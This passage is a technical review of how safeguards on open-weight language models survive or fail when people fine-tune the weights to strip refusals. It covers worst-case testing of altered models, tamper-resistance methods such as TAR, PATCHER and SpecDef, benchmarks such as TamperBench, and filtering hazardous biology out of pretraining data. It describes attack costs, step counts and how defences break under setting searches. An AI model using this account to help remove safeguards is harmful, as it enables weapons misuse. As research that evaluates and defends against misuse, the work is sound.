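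The researchers compared the altered models with OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test.

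Among open-weight models, the altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology. Before alteration, another open-weight model scored close to it on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not substantially advance it. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

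The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same training or tools. But they may have underestimated what a skilled attacker could achieve, because they used simple tools and fairly little specialist training data. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Wallace and colleagues add that a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level even if each adds only a little.

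### What later developers have tested

Dombrowski and colleagues looked at public reports in 2025 and found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Practice has varied since then.

Thinking Machines ran such a test before releasing Inkling in July 2026. It trained versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models already provide. The company concluded that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight release. It gave no scores for the altered versions in its account of the test, so outsiders cannot tell how close they came to exceeding existing models.

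Meta did not run this kind of test when it assessed a coding model with 32 billion weights. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the company assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and that it intends to explore the approach in future. The assumption is weak because a non-expert can download a copy that someone else has altered.

Reflection AI's biology tests of Beam show why developers should measure knowledge and refusals separately. Beam refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate among 13 open-weight models. It also scored 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, slightly ahead of every other model and well above the 31% reference score for human experts. This suggests that someone who removed Beam's refusals could get at least as much knowledge from it as from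 the other models, even though its refusal rate makes it look like one of the safer ones.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines have shown what remains after someone removes the safeguards from their own open-weight models, so *Guardrails Under Test* goes too far in claiming that no major developer of such models has done this. The question is still open for some of the most capable releases, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights became public in July 2026.

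Tse and colleagues consider worst-case testing necessary before an open release, because ordinary tests show only the minimum an attacker could get from a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for such testing, but cautions that researchers do not yet know how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

### Willing models and useful ones

A model that never refuses is dangerous only if its answers help. Suppose a harmful project depends on ten pieces of advice and fails if any of them is wrong. A model that gives correct advice 55% of the time gets all ten right about 0.3% of the time, while one that is right 85% of the time gets all ten right about 20% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the user cannot spot them, but it shows how a moderate difference in reliability can greatly change the chance of completing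 a long task.

Reflection AI tried to measure directly how much useful help a model gives. It gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using only an AI model. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored their written plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but a single Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

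Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial is too small to support this firmly. Only one of ten people scored above zero, which is consistent with a true rate of above-zero scores anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, at 95% confidence. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it compares the two models but cannot measure how much either one helped. The scores don't show what a skilled user could do with an altered copy of Beam.

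Tech Against Terrorism compared models' answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond that. In 15% of responses, the models warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. A test that only looks for words of refusal would wrongly count these answers as refusals.

Cybersecurity shows how missing safeguards can quickly become dangerous as models grow more capable. In 2025, removing gpt-oss's refusals added little danger because the model could not carry out a network attack. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways to exploit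 software flaws. The British institute warned, in a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), that defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's most advanced cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards.

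## Training refusals to survive modification

Ordinary refusal training does not teach a model to keep refusing after someone modifies its weights. Since 2023, researchers have tried to train for this. During training, they make a temporary copy of the model, tamper with it as an attacker might, and check how safe it still is. They then adjust the original weights so that the next altered copy will be safer.

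Suppose one version of a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests on release but only 20% after someone briefly tampers with it to remove its safeguards. Another version refuses 97% on release and 70% after the same tampering. Ordinary refusal training favours the first version, while training against simulated tampering favours the second.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which many later studies use for comparison. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals from preference training. The trainers then repeat four steps:

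1. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy in a way that weakens its safeguard. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps. At each step, the program processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.
2. They measure how unsafe the altered copy has become and calculate which change to its weights would make it safer.
3. They measure how well the original model still handles ordinary text and calculate which change would keep it useful.
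4. They apply both changes to the original weights and discard the copy.

The training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(A(θ))] + λ_keep · L_keep(θ).

Here A(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked copy is still safe, and L_keep is low when the original model is still useful. The two λ values set how much each goal counts.

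L_keep has two parts. The first is the model's ordinary error in predicting harmless text. The second is the squared distance between the model's internal states on that text during this training and before it began. This second part discourages changes to how the model handles harmless subjects.

An exact calculation would trace how a small change in the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which takes a great deal of computing. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed displacement d, so that A(θ) = θ + d, and assumes that whatever change makes θ + d safer is also the right change for θ. This shortcut works best if a real attack pushes the weights in much the same direction as the simulated ones.

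The choice of L_TR also matters. To keep hazardous knowledge out of reach, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next token, and eventually it stayed uncertain throughout the simulated attack. When they instead rewarded the model for a high attacker's loss, the loss exploded for the first few steps, but then the simulated attacker recovered. For refusals, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), so that the attacked copy would still prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

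### TAR in its developers' tests

TAR protected refusals only slightly. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to an average of 72.5% of adversarial prompts without TAR and 63.9% with it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

The method did much better at stopping a model from relearning hazardous knowledge that its trainers had suppressed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice proxy for such knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. It also shows scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, excluding the subjects closest to each hazardous field.

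| Field | WMDP, no defence | WMDP with TAR, before attacks | WMDP with TAR, average after attacks | MMLU, no defence | MMLU with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The biology results are averages over 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With the best of the four other methods compared, the biology score climbed back to 61.3%. TAR's resistance was uneven, and some attacks that differed from the simulated ones were more successful against it. An average can also hide a serious failure, because a misuser needs only one attack that works. If 25 attacks had left the score at 34% and one had restored it to 65%, the average would still be 35.2%.

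### Other ways to resist retraining

Some defences disrupt the internal states that harmful text produces in a model. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes a method that trains these states to look like random noise, which is meant to leave later training little to recover. A related method, representation rerouting, pushes the states away from their original direction. *Representation Noising* acknowledges that its method's success depends heavily on training settings, including the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The paper also reports a stronger attack that defeated the method, but only in an appendix and not in the main results.

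Self-defeating defences, such as SEAM, are meant to ruin a model's general abilities if someone trains it on harmful material. Researchers designed the similarly named "self-destructing models" of 2023 to resist learning harmful tasks, not to lose their general abilities. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites both but proposes deceiving the attacker instead. Casper and colleagues describe another form of deception, in which developers teach a model false information about hazardous procedures so that anyone who removes its refusals gets wrong instructions. So far, such edits generalise unreliably and can disrupt related information that was correct.

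A third approach makes retraining slow. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, explain it through the shape of the loss. Training moves the weights downhill, and where the slope changes sharply, each step has to be small to avoid overshooting. For an efficient standard training method under idealised conditions, the guaranteed number of steps, k, is about

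k ≈ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1.

L measures how sharply the slope can change, θ₀ is the starting weights, θ* is the weights the attacker wants, and ε is how close the loss must come to its minimum. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 100.

Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, rewrites a few layers so that the model gives practically the same answers but L becomes very large. This took under 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights. Scores on general tests changed by at most one point, yet at a strong enough setting, ordinary fine-tuning broke the model before it could learn the harmful material.

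SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A clinic could not adapt the protected model to write patient letters, and a programmer could not teach it a neglected language, so its users would lose one of the main reasons to choose open weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might block only some kinds of training.

### The main outside test

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, each with up to eight billion weights, against nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate harmless adaptation, six use harmful training data, and one disturbs the model's internal states while it runs. For each pairing of model and tampering, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging result.

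They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates each from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. It does not measure whether the answer was correct. They also excluded any attack that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. Without that limit, some of the most "harmful" models were hardly useful for anything. For example, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers looked only for the most harmful answers.

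Every model's worst score exceeded 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller checks on larger models gave similar results, with 0.88 for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 0.93 for a Llama model with 70 billion.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B whose developers had already added a defence. TAR gave the clearest improvement, a modest drop in the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, less than half the undefended model's 0.45. About 0.08 of that loss came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so this damage does not count against TAR.

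Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences barely changed average harmfulness after deliberate attacks on the two models that already had safety training. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09 and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

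### Better results against weak attacks

Several of these defences assume a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tested two of them against a short attack in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. They first tuned each defence's settings to the model, then searched again for the most damaging version of the attack.

Tuning helped considerably in some cases. Booster, which trains a model to be less sensitive to a small simulated harmful update, cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the version of Llama 3 8B without instruction training. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-trained Llama. In five of six cases, tuning also reduced the damage to general ability. But against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

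The weak attack resembles what might happen if a developer fine-tuned a model on a large collection of text without noticing a few harmful passages. A defence that works only against such attacks could still help that developer. TamperBench also found that a defence called CRL, which disrupts harmful internal states, gave some protection against entirely harmless fine-tuning. Average harmfulness afterwards was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 for the undefended model. CRL gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks.

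### Why outside testers find less resistance

Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers had found resistance to only several hundred training steps. Hossain and colleagues describe both figures in steps, but a single step can use several examples. At eight examples per step, 400 steps use 3,200 examples, so the two findings can be consistent.

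Units explain only part of the gap. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to thousands of steps. Outside testers then found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training data, and its developers confirmed this. The paper now claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

The larger difference is in how people test. Developers usually choose a list of attacks and report how the defence performs against them, whereas outside testers search for settings that break it. If, for example, each combination of settings has a 5% chance of defeating a defence and the trials are independent, someone who tries 40 combinations has about an 87% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87). A developer can therefore accurately report that a defence passed a small set of tests, even if it would fail a search like TamperBench's.

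Rosati and colleagues showed how much the settings matter when they retested ten earlier defences on hazardous biology knowledge. They varied how far each training step could move the weights and counted the steps until a model's WMDP biology score passed 60%. In the gentlest setting, TAR held for all 510 steps of the test. In the other four it gave way after between 66 and 126 steps on average. The undefended model took between 10 and 30 steps in those four settings, so TAR still made relearning roughly three to seven times as long. (The undefended model also started with a higher score, which accounts for some of the difference.)

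A defence trained against a narrow set of simulated attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest that more varied simulations might give broader protection. They also point out that research has concentrated on fine-tuning, although other changes, such as compressing a model or merging it with another, can weaken its safeguards too.

### Measuring resistance during an attack

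A single score at the end of an attack misses how long a defence lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose testing the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point t, they multiply safety by capability:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t).

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under the TRS(t) curve. If the attack's length is scaled to 1, TRI is the average TRS over the attack.

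For example, two models could both start with a safety score of 0.7 and keep a capability score of 0.6 throughout. Safety suddenly drops to 0.35 after 400 steps in the first model and after 50 in the second. Both end with the same product of capability and safety, 0.21, but the first has a TRI of 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.35) = 0.378, and the second has a TRI of 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.35) = 0.231.

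Dahlgren and Muhamed compared 11 models. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal states during training, scored 0.321. The closest undefended model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.316, a difference too small to mean much with only 100 questions per test. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model scored highest, at 0.358, with no special defence. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the paper's table but 0.161 in its text.

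TAR's component scores help explain its low rank. Its average capability score was 0.144. Its average safety score was 0.917, which means it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, which would fit TamperBench's finding about the answer format.

The TRI is useful for comparing defences against attackers with a small, fixed budget. A determined misuser cares about the best model they can end up with, regardless of how long the defence held, so a worst-case score like TamperBench's is a better measure of the risk they pose. The TRI as Dahlgren and Muhamed calculated it also measures knowledge rather than willingness to refuse, so a model that knows little biology gets a high safety score even if it never refuses a request.

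### Simulating longer attacks

TAR's simulated attacks are much shorter than many real ones. Lengthening them quickly increases the compute required, because TAR runs new attacks for every update of the original weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) presents PATCHER, a method that needs less compute. PATCHER simulates one attack of 300 steps, records the total displacement δ of the weights, and reuses δ for 1,000 defensive updates. It repeats this process with a new attack each time, for 15 rounds in all.

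The defensive updates reduce the loss

α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ),

where L_safe is the model's loss on safe answers. The first part rewards safe behaviour after the simulated attack and the second rewards it before. The developers set α to 0.5, because using only the first part could make the model incoherent.

They also derived a bound on the relative error σ in the direction of a defensive update. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

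σ ≤ η[M₋T_real + M₊G(T_real − T_sim)].

T_real and T_sim are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks, with T_sim no larger than T_real, and η is the size of each step. M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the slopes of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G limits the ratio between those slopes. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term, but the first term still grows with the length of the real attack. The guarantee therefore weakens against a persistent attacker even when the simulated attack is as long as the real one.

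The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone. After a 2,000-step attack that trained it on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, it gave harmful answers to the following shares of a standard set of prompts.

| Source of the harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source used in PATCHER's training | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
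| A second source | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| A third source | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER worked well against familiar data but barely helped against the third source. Its protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, and lengthening it further brought smaller gains. Training took 2.25 hours, or 1.55 hours when the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

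PATCHER also made the model more resistant to attacks that use prompts to get round its refusals rather than changing its weights. One automated method of finding such prompts succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% after ordinary safety training.

PATCHER's developers produced these results, and they had less reason to find good settings for TAR than for their own method. TAR also looked better in its developers' tests than in later ones, so PATCHER needs testing with a search as thorough as TamperBench's before anyone relies on it.

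### A limit on slowing retraining

Rosati and colleagues proved that a broad class of defences cannot stop a capable attacker merely by making training slow. Under standard assumptions, a defence that leaves a model's answers unchanged can slow training without limit only by making certain values in the model's weight matrices very large. An attacker who understands the defence can reduce these values again by making the model larger. If the largest value is M, making the model about k times as large is enough to reduce it to M^(1/k). When M is a million, doubling the model's size reduces the value to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces it to 100.

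The computation an attacker needs therefore grows much more slowly than the strength of the defence. In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights, making SpecDef 100 times as strong raised the model size needed to undo it from about four to about ten times that of the protected model. At worst, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The added expense is minor for a small model and significant for a very large one, but it is far less than the cost of training a comparable model from scratch.

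The proof concerns how fast training can go, so it does not rule out defences that leave an attacker with more to teach the model. Some recent work takes this approach. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to stop a released model from acquiring a chosen capability through later training, rather than to preserve its refusals.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter chosen knowledge out of the training text and also suppress it in the model during pretraining. They used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. To make a model with one billion weights predict that text as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. Casper and colleagues had suggested that tamper-resistance training might work better during pretraining, and this result supports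 their suggestion, though only for a small model.

### Who a higher cost would stop

Casper and colleagues estimate that even against a defence that lasts for thousands of steps, an attack could take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that researchers do not know how much the difficulty of getting suitable training data would hinder attackers.

Developers who modify models for harmless purposes stand to gain the most from refusals that survive modification. A clinic adapting a model to write letters is not trying to defeat its refusals, so a defence that survives ordinary fine-tuning may be enough. Rosati and colleagues distinguish this kind of safety from security against an adversary, and consider slower retraining useful mainly for the former. The clinic can also fine-tune more carefully. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) attempts to preserve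 safety during such adaptation, but methods like this don't stop a user who chooses not to use them.

A higher cost may also discourage misusers with little skill or money from altering a model, but only if they have to do it themselves. If tampering costs $50 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is half a cent per person. A defence that made tampering a thousand times as expensive would still raise this to only $5 per person, and one person or group could pay the full $50,000 and give the model away.

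The higher cost could still reduce the number of altered copies. If only a few groups could afford to make them, rather than thousands of people, a download site could keep them from casual misusers more effectively by removing them. But a well-funded group could still make a private copy. Rosati and colleagues conclude that high training costs would not stop a state that wanted to remove a model's safeguards to develop weapons.

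## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can filter the pretraining data to keep a model from learning dangerous information, whereas refusal training, guard models and tamper-resistant training mostly aim to stop people from using what it has already learned. They remove text about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, before training begins, so that someone who later strips out every refusal can get little information about that subject from the model. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* gives the example that a model that has not learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses.

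Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is meant to produce a model that cannot answer dangerous requests, instead of one that refuses them. This suits models that people run themselves, because the gap is in the weights of every copy and users cannot switch it off as they could a guard model. But the gap affects every user, so a vaccine researcher who downloads the model cannot get an answer by showing a good reason for asking.

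### How a filtering pipeline works

Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read or for a large model to check at a reasonable cost. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore filtered in stages to remove text related to the biology questions in WMDP, the public proxy for hazardous knowledge.

1. **Cheap screening.** A large language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on dual-use biology, which gave a list of 6,178 terms. A simple program then looked for these terms in every document. About 92% of documents passed at this stage and went straight into the training data.
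2. **A classifier for doubtful documents.** A small language model read the rest and scored each from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Some were papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge outside a scientific journal.
3. **A threshold.** The program removed any document with a passage that scored above a chosen value.
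4. **Training from scratch.** The researchers trained new models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of what remained. The last 50 billion tokens contained extra scientific text.

The most thorough version of this filter added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model. This is a small addition for a developer who is about to train a new model, but fixing a finished model this way requires training it again from scratch.

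### The cost of each mistake

Precision and recall apply to these filters as they do to guard models. Here, precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes.

If the filter misses dangerous text (low recall), the model learns from it, and the developer cannot undo that once the weights are public. If the filter removes too much harmless text (low precision), the model may be ignorant of ordinary medicine or biology in ways that standard tests do not detect.

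O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. On their broader test set, the word list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision in actual use must have been lower, because more than a third of the documents in that set were hazardous, and such documents are much rarer on the web. Their other figures allow a rough estimate. The word list flagged 8.4% of about 410 million documents, but with the classifier added and its threshold at 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94%. If 0.94% is close to the true share of hazardous documents, only about one in nine of the documents the word list flagged was hazardous, and the other 31 million or so were harmless. At 98% recall, the word list would still have missed nearly 80,000 hazardous documents.

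In their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous.

Discarding harmless text may matter more for large models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines filters meant to improve the quality of training text, not its safety, and finds that language models can do best with no filter. Safety filters have a different purpose, but they remove text from the same limited supply.

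A classifier that does well in a test can still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways for Anthropic to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On documents generated for the test, a large model with written instructions was the most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. But when the researchers filtered training data with the small classifier and used the large model to check what it flagged, the resulting language model answered hazardous questions slightly more accurately than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the generated documents. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training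 run.

With the small classifier alone, Anthropic's filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed a third of the model's margin over guessing:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues did not test whether someone could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

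### What the filtered models did not know

*Deep Ignorance* reports a larger effect and measures it more carefully. Models can often answer WMDP questions without knowing any biology. For example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models got 405 of the 1,273 questions right without being shown the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also used a second test that never shows the model the options side by side, and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

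| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

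When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, perhaps because some questions contain clues to their answers. The researchers saw no overall loss of unrelated abilities, although filtering with the word list alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. None of these models was strong. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

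### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers chosen as a proxy for hazardous material, for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences, which disrupt a finished model's internal states when it processes hazardous text. They left TAR out of the comparison because it had performed poorly in outside tests.

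More than 10,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous subjects, whereas the earlier defences quickly stopped working. A clinic that fine-tunes a filtered model to write letters would therefore not add dangerous knowledge by accident, since the letters contain none.

Casper overstated the filtered model's resistance to deliberate retraining when the paper came out. The University of Oxford (2025) quoted him as saying that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". By the paper's own account, 10,000 steps is not very much, and someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the same 300 million tokens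 as roughly enough to recover the lost performance, and put the computing cost at under $100.

Their estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Assembling text on dangerous methods might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, although nobody has measured how good the text has to be.

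The researchers also tried to misinform the models, rather than just keep them ignorant, by adding false biology to the final phase of training. This did not help, and models trained on the false documents often scored higher on the hazardous questions than models whose training data had only been filtered, possibly because even wrong text about biology made them better at guessing.

### Filtering single tokens

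Removing whole documents is crude. If a long, otherwise harmless article contains one dangerous paragraph, developers must either discard the whole article or leave the paragraph in the training data. Leaving it in is risky because models can learn a surprising amount from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove knowledge of it while keeping the related subject of biology. No dataset provides the label they needed for every token, so they made their own with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into thousands of features, many of which a person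 can describe in words. They chose 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to adjoining tokens, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.

Running this tool on all the training text would have cost too much, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term.

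The researchers compared two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but training does not reward it for predicting them. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss becomes

L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log π_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model can still learn something about medical words from their effect on the words that follow. The second way, removal, prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a marker that means "hidden". The surrounding text then makes less sense, but the model never sees the medical words at all.

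Rathi and Radford express the result as a compute slowdown,

S = C_filtered / C_unfiltered.

C_filtered is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Their ratio, S, was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal for models with 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, the model trained with token removal did no better than an ordinary model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. Its scores on two medical exams were close to what guessing would give. It lost a little ability in biology and no measurable ability in more distant subjects.

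Undoing the filter is far easier than the figure of 7,000 might suggest. Rathi and Radford measured this separately by counting the medical tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered one. Token removal required 13 times as many as RMU, an unlearning method that alters a finished model, and document filtering required 1.5 times as many as RMU. Restoring the knowledge therefore took roughly nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering.

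Glarou and Jaggi, who mainly studied how to suppress medical knowledge during pretraining, found a smaller advantage. At one billion weights, their token-filtered model needed about 230,000 tokens of medical articles to catch up, and their document-filtered model needed about 100,000, roughly the length of a novel. Both figures are far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it can answer technical questions, and a model probably learns the style of a subject well before its facts.

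All these results depend on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small rise in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a weak classifier if the model is large enough to learn other subjects from what remains, but it also lowers performance on all subjects.

### Refusing what a model does not know

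A model that knows nothing about a subject may still answer questions about it. When asked about dry lips, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models linked them to cancer and heart disease. A refusal would serve a worried user better, so a filtered model still needs refusal training.

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes it harder to teach a model to refuse, as some researchers had expected on the theory that a model must understand a danger to recognise it. They trained their models to refuse everyday health questions and answer ordinary instructions as usual. The model with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked badly, because that model refused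 ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

Their explanation is that the model only has to separate words it has been trained to predict from words it has not, which is easier than judging harm. This also implies a limit. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach one to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease. A biology filter might similarly make it harder for a model to separate vaccine questions from weapons questions.

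### Does filtering hold up in larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that the gap in medical ability between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found the same effect of model size in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. For example, the open version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

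Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models had to predict the effects of mutations. As model size increased, the models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the others on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

Leaving out the data was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But most of the missing data is public, which removes the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on for text. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the data or to the models themselves.

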